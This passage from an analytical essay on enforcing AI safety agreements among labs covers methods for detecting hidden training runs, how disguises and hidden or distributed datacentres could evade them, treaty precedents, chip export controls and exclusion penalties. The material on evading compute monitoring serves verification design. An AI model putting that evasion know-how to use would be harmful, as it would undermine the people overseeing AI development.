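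Researchers have made more progress on measuring what chips do. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used readings from chips' own sensors, such as temperature, power and memory use, to tell training from other work. The classifier was right 98.2 percent of the time overall, but only 43 to 87 percent on the hardest disguised cases. It wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of the work that wasn't training.

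Even at that error rate, most flags can be wrong, because most of what an inspector checks will be innocent. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 jobs are forbidden training runs, and the classifier catches 98.9 percent of them, as it did with training runs in the tests. It flags about 99 real violations and about 303 innocent jobs, so only about a quarter of its flags are correct. Such a flag is a good reason to investigate, but it is too weak to be a good reason for suspending an agreement.

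Chip readings also pass through software that the operator controls, so the operator could forge them or replay old ones, as Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) point out in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*. They instead clamped a probe onto the power supply of a single Nvidia chip and used it to distinguish training, ordinary use of a model and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy. An inspector could own such a probe but would need access to the hardware, and nobody knows yet how well the method works on other chips.

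*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested whether a meter on a whole data centre's power supply could detect large training runs. These runs alternate between computing and communication, which makes their power use rise and fall about once a second. In simulations, the method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. Even at that rate, an inspector who acted on every alarm would soon act on a false one. A day contains 288 five-minute windows, so if they are independent, an innocent facility has about a 94 percent chance of at least one false alarm a day.

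Kimpson and colleagues avoid this by combining the evidence over many windows. The combined test had a false-alarm rate of about 0.1 percent per run and caught 87 percent of runs within a day, even when operators used the most effective disguise in the study. In small-scale training, this disguise also nearly doubled the computing power needed for the same result. Used as q and e, these figures would easily satisfy the condition above. But they come from simulated data centres, and other regular workloads, including some legitimate ways of running finished models in bulk, could set off the alarm.

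A meter only helps at a site the inspectors know about. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced can be traced to the company that owns them, and further tracing would probably leave about a million unaccounted for. A facility equivalent to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips would be difficult to hide, but nobody can completely rule out a hidden one. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a seabed data centre could support training on that scale under demanding conditions, and that inspectors would need several overlapping methods to find one.

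The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is more confident. Its draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), relies on chip sales records and satellite images, and suggests that inspectors might visit aluminium smelters to check that they haven't been converted into data centres. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* calls it highly unlikely that anyone could hide a training run by spreading it over many sites. But MIRI has an interest in showing that its agreement would work, and Scher and Thiergart's report for MIRI listed distributed training among the main difficulties. A cheater will also choose the route that is hardest to detect, so q should be the chance of catching that route, not the average across all routes.

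For an agreement among well-known AI companies, secret sites are probably a smaller problem than secret activities at known sites. A power meter might show that C is training, which the labs' rule allows, but not how capable the model is or whether C passed the test. Baker and colleagues say that distinguishing training from ordinary use is too coarse a check for verifying most of the rules they consider. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) describes one workable scheme for inspecting the work itself without exposing trade secrets, which combines special hardware in data centres with a separate data centre that all sides have verified. Until something like that exists, the best evidence of C's breach would probably come from people with access, such as its own staff or the embedded evaluators that Amodei proposes.

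Drafters can also choose rules that are easier to check. War on the Rocks draws this lesson from the nuclear test-ban talks of 1963, when negotiators left out underground tests, the category that required intrusive inspection. Labs could likewise promise to admit evaluators or hand over complete training logs, with a refusal counting as a breach in itself. Everyone could see a refusal, whereas the parties could argue for months over whether a model is past a threshold.

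### The dispute that ended the INF Treaty

The model above assumes that all parties see the same alarm. The parties to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty disagreed about the facts for years. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the treaty on 8 December 1987. It banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and inspections continued until 2001.

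In July 2014, the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which it later identified as the 9M729. Russia denied the accusation, and in January 2019 said the missile's range was 480 kilometres. According to the United States, Russia had tested the missile over forbidden distances from a fixed launcher and over permitted distances from a mobile one, to hide what the mobile version could do. Much of the American evidence was secret intelligence. Russia in turn accused the United States of, among other things, having missile-defence launchers in Romania that could fire banned cruise missiles.

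The two countries had a joint commission to discuss compliance, but it had no power to settle disputes about the facts. On 4 December 2018, the United States gave Russia 60 days to return to compliance. On 1 February 2019, it announced that it would suspend its obligations the next day and withdraw in six months. Russia responded on 2 February by suspending the treaty too, and the treaty ended on 2 August. Russia then said it would not deploy such missiles unless the United States did, but dropped this restraint in August 2025.

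A trusted judge might not have saved the treaty. American officials also complained that the treaty didn't limit China, so Washington had a reason to leave whatever Russia did. And if Russia wanted the missile more than the treaty, suspension gave it the outcome it preferred. In the model, P is then at least as high as R for the cheater, so the right side of the condition is zero or negative, and no rate of detection would deter cheating. Still, the lack of an agreed finding made leaving easier for both governments, because each could tell its own public that the other had destroyed the treaty.

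### The Iran snapback

The drafters of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal had the opposite worry, that a political ally of Iran would block any response to a breach. Iran had accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. If the UN Security Council had to vote to restore the sanctions, Russia or China could veto the decision. The drafters therefore made the return of sanctions the default, through a mechanism known as snapback. The Arms Control Association's *European Countries Move to Restore UN Sanctions on Iran* explains that once a participant gave notice of serious non-performance, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to continue the relief. Any permanent member could veto that resolution.

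The United States left the deal in May 2018 and restored its own sanctions. A year later, Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in stages, which it described as a response to the other side's failures. The United States tried to use the snapback in 2020, although it had already left the deal. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members refused to treat its notice as valid, according to a statement quoted in Iran International's *E3 says Iran left no choice but to reimpose UN sanctions*.

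France, Germany and Britain, known as the E3, triggered the snapback mechanism on 28 August 2025. In their letter, reproduced in Iran Watch's *E3 Foreign Ministers’ Notification* (2025), each acted in its own name and cited "significant non-performance" by Iran. UKPOL's *UK, France and Germany trigger UN ‘snapback’ over Iran* reports that they had offered to delay if Iran resumed negotiations with the United States, met its obligations to international inspectors and addressed its stock of highly enriched uranium. Russia proposed a six-month extension during which nobody could use the snapback. The National (2025) says the Europeans saw this as a way to let the mechanism expire unused.

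On 26 September, the Council rejected a delay. Six earlier resolutions came back into force at midnight GMT on 28 September, according to a joint statement on the German Federal Foreign Office's website. Iran replied that the E3 had effectively left the deal through their own conduct and so had lost the right to use the mechanism, according to bne IntelliNews' *EU and UK reimpose nuclear sanctions on Iran following snapback mechanism activation*. Iran also moved to suspend an inspection agreement, as Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* reports.

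The mechanism worked as designed, since no ally of Iran could stop it. But it did not bring Iran back into compliance within the 30 days, and the response put inspections at further risk. Snapback was not the only cause, because Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June and inspectors had already lost access to some of them. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group told The National that the Europeans had not given Iran "a real exit ramp". The E3 also had little time left to wait for diplomacy to work, because their power to use the mechanism expired in October.

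### Designing the trigger and the response

Under the snapback, one participant's complaint was enough to start the process, while Article 60 requires unanimity before the other parties can suspend a treaty for everyone. An AI agreement could choose something in between. Suppose three reviewers examine each case independently. Each recognises a real breach 70 percent of the time and wrongly finds one 10 percent of the time. With the payoffs used above, the number of reviewers who must agree makes a large difference:

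| Reviewers who must find a breach | q | e | Largest gain from cheating deterred | Value of complying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 97.3% | 27.1% | 3.7 | 15.8 |
| Two of three | 78.4% | 2.8% | 10.9 | 26.0 |
| All three | 34.3% | 0.1% | 6.1 | 29.8 |

Letting any single reviewer declare a breach catches nearly every cheat, but it deters least because a mistaken finding soon ends the agreement, so a cheater has less to lose. If the gain from cheating is 2, unanimity works best because it deters cheating and almost never ends the agreement wrongly. If the gain is 8, only the majority rule deters cheating. Real reviewers would do worse than this because they would look at the same evidence and tend to make the same mistakes. Unanimity also fails completely if one reviewer is C's ally. A and B shouldn't make the finding themselves when it would release them from burdensome duties. The drafters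 should decide beforehand whether a party that has left, or is itself in breach, can complain.

The standard of proof can vary with the response. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors with an ambiguous finding first ask for clarification, then investigate the suspicious site or team more closely. If that isn't enough, the inspectors could ask for more intrusive access and, in extreme cases, demand that the suspect turn off some or all of its computing clusters during the investigation. Baker and colleagues also propose partial penalties for ambiguous findings, so that a party can't commit a serious violation through a series of steps that are each ambiguous. In the running example, a reading from a power meter could justify questions to C, while only a confirmed finding would stop A and B sharing their research.

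The party in breach also needs time to correct the breach. The grace period was 60 days in the INF case and 30 under the snapback, but C could use either to continue the training run in dispute. The agreement could require C to pause that run until the reviewers decide. The pause would do C real harm if it turned out to be innocent, so the reviewers should have a short deadline. C could also abuse the grace period by cheating, correcting the problem just in time and cheating again. Drafters could prevent this by allowing only one grace period a year for the same duty.

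The response doesn't have to be permanent either. With q at 50 percent and e at 5 percent, suspending the agreement for four periods is enough to deter a gain of 2, though three is slightly too few. Complying is then worth 27.3 to each lab instead of 23.8, because a false alarm interrupts cooperation for four periods instead of ending it. If q falls to 30 percent, the suspension has to last eight periods. Better monitoring therefore allows shorter suspensions, which also makes it easier for labs to accept the agreement.

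A temporary suspension can end on a fixed date or when C complies again. A fixed date is simple, but C might return without having changed anything. If compliance is the condition, somebody has to certify it, preferably the reviewers who found the breach. Under the Vienna Convention, parties to a suspended treaty must not obstruct its resumption. A and B could apply this by keeping their monitoring staff and equipment in place.

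AI adds a difficulty, because C may still have the model it trained in breach. If C can keep the model once it passes the test, it keeps much of what it gained by cheating. If it has to delete the model, it may prefer to stay outside the agreement. A compromise would be to let C rejoin if it locks the model away, gives the reviewers access to check, and neither sells the model nor uses it for research until C passes the test. C would keep the model but lose most of the head start it gained by cheating.

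## Excluding parties that do not comply

Parties usually suspend an agreement in the hope that the party in breach will start to comply again. Exclusion is for a party that won't comply or that never joined. In the running example, labs A and B could expel C, withdraw the rule's protection from C, or write the rule so that it never covered C. People call all three exclusion, but they have very different effects.

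### Three meanings of exclusion

The most familiar kind of exclusion takes away membership or benefits. For example, A and B might expel C from the body that designs the monitoring test, or stop supplying C with something C needs.

Exclusion can also remove protection, so that others no longer have to follow the rule in their dealings with the non-complying party. In early medieval England, a court could declare a fugitive an outlaw, and anyone could then kill him without punishment. As a milder example, suppose the three labs have promised not to train their models on each other's outputs. If C loses protection, A and B may train their models on the outputs of C's model. Removing protection only makes sense for duties that A and B owe specifically to C. It can't justify dropping the monitoring test, which also protects people outside the dispute, like those whom Article 60 shields from reprisals.

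Finally, drafters can write the rule so that it applies only to those who comply, which raises the compliance rate without reducing the risk. The text might cover "every developer that has adopted the monitoring standard". C hasn't adopted it, so C isn't breaking the rule. The compliance rate rises from 67 percent (two of three labs) to 100 percent (both of the labs the rule now covers). But C still adds a 5 percent risk, so the total is still 6.89 percent.

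A rule about dangerous capabilities can reasonably leave out developers whose models don't have any. Excluding developers becomes a problem when it depends on whether they comply rather than whether their models are dangerous. One remedy is to report compliance as a share of all developers past the capability threshold, including those that never signed.

### A benefit that others can withhold

Taking away a benefit can change C's behaviour only if C wants the benefit and A and B can withhold it from C. The main benefit of a safety rule is lower risk, which A and B cannot withhold from C without withholding it from everyone, including themselves. If all three labs break the rule, the total risk is 14.26 percent. If only C breaks it, the total is 6.89 percent, and C is safer along with everyone else.

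The economist Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, calls such a penalty internal because it comes from the same activity that the agreement regulates. He recommends external penalties instead, which come from some other relationship, such as trade. He also says that a club succeeds only if its members share some good, each gains from membership even after paying its dues, none wants to leave, and members can exclude or penalise outsiders with fairly little harm to themselves.

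The penalty also has to be large enough. If C gains g by skipping the test, and faces a probability q of an exclusion that costs it b, C does better by complying when q × b is greater than g. If skipping the test is worth $200 million to C and the chance of exclusion is 50 percent, the exclusion must cost C more than $400 million. If C can replace 60 percent of what it loses by buying from smugglers or other suppliers, A and B have to withhold something worth more than $1 billion.

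### The Montreal Protocol

The 1987 Montreal Protocol phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. The ozone layer protects every country, including any that went on making CFCs, so the drafters could not withhold that protection and restricted trade instead. The current text, in UNEP's *Article 4*, required parties to ban imports of the first group of chemicals from non-parties starting in 1990, and exports to them starting in 1993. Amendments later extended the bans to more chemicals. Parties must also discourage exports to non-parties of technology for making or using the chemicals, and may not offer new subsidies for such exports.

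The exclusion has limits that an AI agreement could copy. A state counts as a non-party only for the chemicals whose controls it hasn't accepted, so it can lose trade in one chemical and keep it in another. The restrictions on technology and subsidies exempt technology for recycling or destroying the chemicals or developing substitutes, since withholding it would make the damage worse. The parties can also allow trade with a state that hasn't joined if they find that it fully complies with the controls and it has submitted data to show this, so a state can end its exclusion without joining.

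Parties could also lose their trading rights. In a note from the early 1990s, the Global Atmosphere Division explained that parties would count as non-parties for the newly added chemicals unless they ratified the 1990 amendment and submitted data by May 1993.

Members that try to comply but fall behind get gentler treatment. They can report their own difficulties to a committee of ten parties, which looks for the cause and recommends a response. The parties may then offer help, issue a warning or, as a last resort, suspend some of the member's rights under the treaty. In 1995, Russia and several other eastern European countries reported that they would miss the 1996 deadline for ending CFC production. The parties restricted Russia's exports and required it to report on its progress. Foreign donors later helped pay to close its factories, and Russia ended production in 2000.

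By September 2009, every member of the United Nations had ratified the Montreal Protocol. The trade bans were only part of the reason, because a special fund also paid developing countries' extra costs and chemical companies had substitutes they wanted to sell. An AI lab that has to stop training has no such substitute, so an equally strong penalty might achieve less. The bans also did not stop smugglers from bringing large quantities of CFCs into the United States in the 1990s. In 1997 the parties agreed to introduce the compulsory import and export licences described in the WTO's *Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol on protecting the ozone layer*.

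### Climate clubs

The Kyoto Protocol had no penalty for countries that stayed out. *Climate Clubs to Overcome Free-Riding*, a short account of Nordhaus's proposal in *Issues in Science and Technology*, reports that the protocol as first designed would have covered 63 percent of the world's 1990 emissions. By 2012 it covered barely a fifth of world emissions.

In Nordhaus's alternative, every member of a "climate club" keeps its domestic carbon price at or above an agreed target. Members charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members, regardless of how much pollution producing the goods caused. Nordhaus tested this in a model with 15 regions, each of which joins only if it gains from doing so, using four target prices and 11 tariff rates from 0 to 10 percent.

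One of his examples has a target of $25 per ton of carbon dioxide, with every other high-income country already in the club. Without a tariff, joining costs the United States $8.2 billion a year. With a 4 percent tariff, joining makes it $44.1 billion a year better off, because it avoids the other members' tariffs and gains from charging its own. Across the whole model, the results depend heavily on how much the club demands:

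| Target carbon price | No tariff | With a tariff |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | Nobody joins | The club achieves all the possible gains from cooperation at 3 percent or more |
| $25 | Nobody joins | Six of the 15 regions stay out at 1 percent; the club achieves all the possible gains at 3 percent or more |
| $50 | Nobody joins | The club achieves nearly all the possible gains at 5 percent or more; two regions stay out at 6 percent |
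| $100 | Nobody joins | Some regions stay out even at 10 percent |

At medium tariffs, the $100 target leads to a lower average carbon price than the $50 target. Meeting the $100 target is so expensive that most regions prefer to pay the tariff. Few members are then left to charge it, which makes staying out even cheaper. A very strict AI agreement could fail in the same way. If only one small lab accepted a test, the other labs would lose little by doing without that lab's cooperation.

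Later work supports the general idea but predicts a smaller effect. *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?* (Lashkaripour 2025) estimates that a climate club could achieve 33 to 68 percent of what an optimal global carbon price would. Optimal border taxes that are not used to penalize countries for staying out would achieve only 3.4 percent.

Both features that make the tariff attractive are missing in AI. A small tariff benefits the countries that charge it, whereas a company that refuses to sell chips loses the sale. Nordhaus also assumes that outsiders don't retaliate, and his proposal includes new trade law that would forbid retaliation. In October 2025, China tightened export controls on rare earths, which chipmakers and many other manufacturers need, shortly after the United States extended its export blacklist to the subsidiaries of listed companies. Weeks later, both governments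 agreed to suspend these measures for a year.

### Chips and cloud computing

Nvidia designs most of the advanced chips used for AI, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan. The US government uses export licences to control where the chips may go. Since October 2022 it has restricted sales of the best chips to China, mainly for military reasons. These controls are the best evidence so far of how well this kind of exclusion works, although they don't punish anyone for breaking an AI safety rule.

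US policy on selling AI chips to China has changed repeatedly. Business Today's *Three affairs, one resignation* recounts that the Trump administration banned sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, in April 2025. In July it allowed them again in return for 15 percent of the revenue. In December it announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the more powerful H200, with the government taking 25 percent. The buyers did not have to adopt any safety measure to regain access, so a lab excluded from an agreement on similar terms would learn to wait for a deal instead of complying.

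Smugglers also supply chips to China. On 1 October 2026, US authorities arrested the owner of a California computer company on charges of using false paperwork to send more than $300 million of servers there through Malaysia and Singapore, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* describes a March indictment alleging that about $510 million of equipment reached China. Prosecutors say the defendants used substitute servers and switched identification labels to deceive auditors. NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China* reports that one of the accused, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, has pleaded not guilty.

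A developer can also rent chips that it isn't allowed to buy. The largest cloud companies are American, but many smaller operators run data centres abroad. Grunewald (2026) reports in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that Megaspeed, a company in Singapore with close ties to China, bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. He estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips probably provide almost half of China's computing power for AI. The controls have clearly not cut Chinese developers off from chips, though they may have left them with far fewer than they would otherwise have bought.

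Until recently, renting computing power was mostly legal. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Commerce Department had advised that its export rules didn't cover providing computing power as a service, since nothing is shipped to the user. The department's export bureau, BIS (2026), has issued a rule to close this gap. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that it took effect on 19 November. Suppliers need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other listed countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at the equivalent of about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A frontier training run uses many times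 that number.

National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out that the rule also covers chips already in place if an operator later rents them to a listed company. If a data centre won't provide information about its customers, the supplier counts as knowing about a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The naval powers treated Japan's silence about its battleships similarly. The rule is too new for anyone to know how well it works, and WilmerHale questions whether the bureau has the legal authority for it. The bureau had supported a bill to give it such powers, apparently because it thought it needed one.

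None of this would affect C if C were an American company training at home. The government would need other legal powers to restrict an American lab's access to chips, or suppliers would have to write the safety rule into their contracts. Nvidia would lose sales by adding such a term, and it has lobbied against restrictions on exports to China. The big cloud companies have mixed motives. Google and Microsoft could each gain by finding that a rival lab had broken the rule, because Google builds its own frontier models and has invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI.

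### Safety research, markets and government contracts

Labs control their own unpublished safety research and have some experience exchanging it. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of safety tests they had run on each other's models. No lab is publicly known to have cut off a rival for unsafe conduct since then. A and B lose little by withholding research, but a lot of safety research is public anyway, and a lab that skips monitoring may not want the rest. If C does want it, withholding it could make C's models more dangerous. A better approach, modeled on the Montreal exemption for technology that reduces emissions, would be to keep sharing whatever makes C safer and withhold other things, such as a vote on the design of the test.

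Governments control access to their markets. Under the AI Act, for example, the European Commission can require a developer to withdraw a general-purpose model. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered the Chinese developer DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data, and its app disappeared from Italian app stores. But anyone in Italy could download DeepSeek's published model weights and run the model themselves. A ban can still matter to developers who want business customers. Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that a source at a leading Chinese lab told Nikkei Asia that developers there were worried about American restrictions on Chinese open models.

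Government contracts are the easiest of these benefits to refuse, because a government can just buy from another supplier. In July 2025, the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The government was therefore punishing a lab for keeping its restrictions. The people who control a benefit decide what conduct to reward with it, and they may not share the aims of the people who wrote the safety rule.

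### Losing sight of the most dangerous party

Expelling C ends its duties under the agreement as well as its benefits. If C no longer has to admit evaluators, A and B will know less about the lab they have most reason to watch. Iran moved to suspend an inspection agreement after UN sanctions returned. Chip smuggling shows how poor information becomes when trade is hidden. The research institute Epoch AI's estimate of how many advanced Nvidia chips had reached China by the end of 2025 spans a more than fivefold range, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, according to The Blaze's *Nvidia scandal gets crazier* (2026).

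Suppose expulsion makes C more careless, so that its risk rises from 5 to 7 percent. The total risk is then 1 − 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.93, or about 8.85 percent, compared with 6.89 percent if C had broken the rule but stayed in. Threatening expulsion may still be worthwhile, because it could prevent the breach. If C has a 50 percent chance of breaking the rule without the threat, the average total risk is about 4.93 percent. The threat lowers this average only if it reduces the chance of a breach to less than one in three. It is therefore worth making against a lab that might be persuaded, but not against one that will break the rule regardless.

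A and B can lose less information about C if they withdraw some of its benefits but still require it to accept inspection. They might deny C new chips but let it keep renting computing power as long as evaluators have access. The American rule on remote computing could allow a similar arrangement, because it requires licences instead of banning the service. Data centres that already provide significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence. Operators that apply must disclose that they provide this service, though those that expect a refusal have a reason to conceal it.

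### A barrier to smaller and foreign developers

Safety tests often cost about the same for a small company as for a large one. If the monitoring test costs $20 million a year, it takes 0.2 percent of the budget of a lab that spends $10 billion, but 20 percent of the budget of one that spends $100 million. Large labs could therefore reduce competition by agreeing on an expensive test and cutting off everyone who fails to run it. Rivals that jointly refuse to deal with another company may also break competition law.

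Foreign companies also worry that they will be excluded because of where they are based, whatever they do, and the chip controls support that worry. The new American rule requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk that chips will end up in China. American companies operating there are exempt if they report on their shipments. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that chip designers based outside certain countries cannot qualify as "authorized", and that those in Israel in particular face immediate disruption unless they already have approval. A company can face these restrictions without having diverted any chips. The controls would still apply to a Chinese lab that adopted every safeguard OpenAI uses, so they give it no reason to adopt any.

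The best reply is to judge outsiders by their conduct, as the Montreal Protocol does. A foreign lab that passed the monitoring test would get the same treatment as a member, whether or not it had signed. An independent body should decide who passes, because A and B would gain from failing a competitor.

Labs that cannot afford the test should be treated differently. Nordhaus would exempt poor countries from his club until their income per person reached a set level, but exempting small AI companies could be dangerous, because a small company might train or obtain a very capable model. A better rule would exempt labs whose models fall below the capability threshold and help small labs above it pay for the test, as the ozone fund helped developing countries with their costs. The large labs may object to subsidising a competitor, but if they refuse both to pay and to relax the test, it is harder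 to believe that they want it only for safety.

### People who had no part in the breach

If A and B persuade cloud companies to cut off C, a hospital that relies on C's model loses access to it. C's customers and most of its staff had no say in whether it ran the test. Broader penalties affect even more people. In about 12 percent of cases in Nordhaus's model, some region ends up worse off than it would be with no club. This is most often South Africa or the group of countries he calls Eurasia. Their economies depend heavily on carbon, so they lose whether they cut emissions or pay the tariff.

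Drafters can avoid much of this harm by choosing what to withhold. If C loses access to new computing power for training, this sets back its next model, but the hospital can go on using the present one. Drafters can also exempt some systems, as the American rule on remote computing does for those that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts. Some harm to bystanders is unavoidable, because a penalty affects a company mostly through its customers, investors and staff. That harm may be justified if the company's unsafe training run endangers millions of people, but it is much harder to justify if the company only filed a report late.

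### Graduated exclusion and a way back

A graduated penalty, which grows with the seriousness of the breach, seems fairer than an all-or-nothing one. But Nordhaus chose a single tariff for every non-member, to make countries focus on the choice between joining and staying out. A simple model shows when he is right. Suppose C can choose what share of its training to monitor. Monitoring all of it costs C 10, and the cost rises with the square of the share, so monitoring half costs 2.5. An all-or-nothing penalty applies in full unless C monitors everything. A graduated penalty shrinks in proportion to the share that C monitors.

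| Largest penalty | Share C monitors under an in-or-out penalty | Share C monitors under a graduated penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0% | 40% |
| 12 | 100% | 60% |
| 20 | 100% | 100% |

If the penalty is worse for C than full compliance, the in-or-out version is at least as good as a graduated penalty and often better. If the penalty is milder than that, C ignores the in-or-out version, much as most regions in Nordhaus's model ignored the $100 target, but a graduated penalty still secures some monitoring. Since chip smuggling and rented computing make exclusion less harmful to a lab, the penalties available in AI may often be weak. But partial monitoring is only worth having if C can't put its most dangerous work in the part that nobody monitors.

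Exclusion can also become harsher over time. C might first lose its vote on the design of the test, then access to new chips after 60 days, and rented computing power after 120 days. As with a grace period, the serious penalties have to begin before C can finish the training run in dispute.

The agreement should also state what C must do to return, because a lab that expects permanent exclusion gains nothing by improving. If C meets those terms, A and B should not be able to keep it out, because they could otherwise use its old breach to get rid of a competitor. Publishing the terms also makes it harder for a government to sell access back to C for a share of the revenue.

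## Asking more of those who comply

Under an added-burden clause, the parties that comply have to do more when another party breaches, whereas exclusion places the burden on the party in breach. Drafters considering an added-burden clause have to decide whether it is fair, and whether extra work by some parties can replace what the others leave undone.

If ten parties each owe 10 units to a shared fund that needs 100, and three don't pay, the fund gets only 70 from the other seven. To fill it, each of the seven would have to pay 100 ÷ 7, or about 14.3 units.

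### Why the seven might still owe 10

Murphy argued in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000) that the seven still owe 10. The book is about beneficence, the duty to make other people's lives better. Murphy thinks the real problem with utilitarianism is that it makes unfair demands on those who comply when others don't. Critics often complain instead that it demands too much.

He treats beneficence as a duty of the whole group. According to Kugelberg and Stemplowska's *Partial Compliance Theory*, he thinks each person owes a fair share of what the group owes, calculated as though everyone will comply. If others default, a complier may have to act differently but does not have to sacrifice more. Each of the seven might therefore have to spend their 10 units differently, but would never have to spend 14.3.

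Murphy's argument covers duties to help people, not duties to avoid harming them, which each person owes individually. A lab's duty to run the monitoring test is mostly a duty not to endanger others, so lab A owes it in full whatever labs B and C do. The debate about fair shares matters more for work the labs could do together, such as paying for safety research, watching for attacks or building defences.

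Murphy hesitated to call the larger demand unfair in the ordinary sense, because it treats every complier alike. Horton (2011), in *Fairness and Fair Shares*, replies with the example of a prison warden who promises a prisoner extra rations for a month of extra work, then insists on a second month. The warden would be unfair to each prisoner even if he did this to all of them. Horton thinks fairness requires spreading a common task over everyone who ought to contribute, including those who don't.

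### The drowning children

The main objection to Murphy's view comes from rescue cases. In an example based on the philosopher Peter Singer's work, ten children are drowning in a pond, and any one of the ten adults standing beside it could save them all. Nine adults walk away. Most people think the last adult should save all the children if she can do so without unreasonable sacrifice. It doesn't seem to matter whether the other nine left or a fallen tree blocked their way.

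If her share is fixed, she has to save only one child. Horton reads Murphy as accepting this result. Kugelberg and Stemplowska read him as allowing that his principle may not apply to some special emergencies, but would apply to repeated ones. On either reading, his principle would probably apply to a fund that parties pay into every year.

The blog post *fair shares and others responsibilities* (2008) replies to Murphy that if compliers shouldn't have to suffer because of other people's moral failings, neither should the people who still need help, whose suffering would be much worse.

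David Miller (2013), in *Taking up the slack*, asks the same question about rescues, fishing quotas and cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. He reaches a conclusion close to Murphy's by rejecting the premise that a defaulter is like a fallen tree. The three defaulters, unlike trees, are responsible moral agents who still owe their 30 units, and he thinks it would be wrong to require the seven to provide them. The seven may have humanitarian reasons to contribute more, but justice doesn't require it. Kugelberg and Stemplowska answer that people don't usually treat a wrongdoer's responsibility as a reason to refuse to help the victim.

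Anja Karnein rejects Murphy and Miller's shared premise that the relations among contributors determine what they owe to everyone else. In her view, the seven can owe the extra money to the people who need it even though the three remain responsible and paying is unfair to the seven.

Stemplowska rejects the premise that shares stay fixed. She would divide the group's duty again whenever somebody drops out, so if five of the ten adults leave the pond, each of those remaining must save two children. She points out that if adults arrive at the pond one after another, any moment chosen for fixing their shares is arbitrary. And if one adult quickly saves all ten children, fixed shares would leave the other nine with a duty to save children who are no longer in the water. If those duties lapse, a person's share depends on what others do.

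The argument about timing is weaker against a written agreement, which can specify a date for setting shares. A defender of Murphy could also say that other people's conduct may reduce a share but never increase it. That position is consistent, but the defender would have to explain why reductions should be treated differently from increases.

Horton takes a middle position. He thinks the unfairness counts for little when the extra cost is small and the benefit is great, as it is when one passer-by has to save two children instead of one. It counts for more as the cost rises, and at some point it may justify refusing even when other people would benefit greatly. A drafter could apply this idea by capping what each complier pays, for example at 15 units:

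| Parties that default | Share each complier needs to pay to fill the fund | Size of fund if compliers pay only 10 | Size of fund if compliers pay up to 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 14.3 | 70 | 100 |
| 4 | 16.7 | 60 | 90 |
| 5 | 20 | 50 | 75 |
| 9 | 100 | 10 | 15 |

The cap covers a few defaults completely. After that, the compliers and the people who rely on the fund share the loss.

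### What the defaulters owe to the compliers

Finley (2023), in *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping*, agrees that it is unfair for compliers to do more than their share, but blames the defaulters instead of the rule. In one example, two children are drowning and one of two adults does nothing, so the other has to save both and only just manages it. The idle adult has wronged both the child he should have saved and the other adult, by leaving his work to her. Finley agrees with Karnein that this unfairness doesn't reduce the duty to step in, but may affect how much compensation the defaulter owes the person who did.

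In the ten-party example, the seven together pay 30 units more than their original shares. If each of the three defaulters later pays the seven 10 units, everyone has paid 10 and the only remaining unfairness is the delay. If only one defaulter pays, each of the seven has still paid about 12.9.

When several parties fail to comply, each can deny that its failure added to the burden on those who did. Finley imagines six drowning children and three swimmers, each of whom can save two easily but no more than three. One swimmer saves three, and the other two save none. Each of those two can say that if he had helped and the other had not, the first swimmer would still have had to save three children to save all six.

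Defaulters can make the same excuse under the 15-unit cap. If five parties default, the other five pay 15 each. If one of the defaulters had paid, the six compliers would have needed to pay 16.7 each to fill the fund, so the cap would still have kept their payments at 15. Finley answers that each defaulter was unwilling to do its part, and that their failures together created the extra burden. Drafters can avoid the dispute by charging each defaulter for the share it didn't pay, regardless of what difference its payment would have made.

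### Where extra effort can replace what is missing

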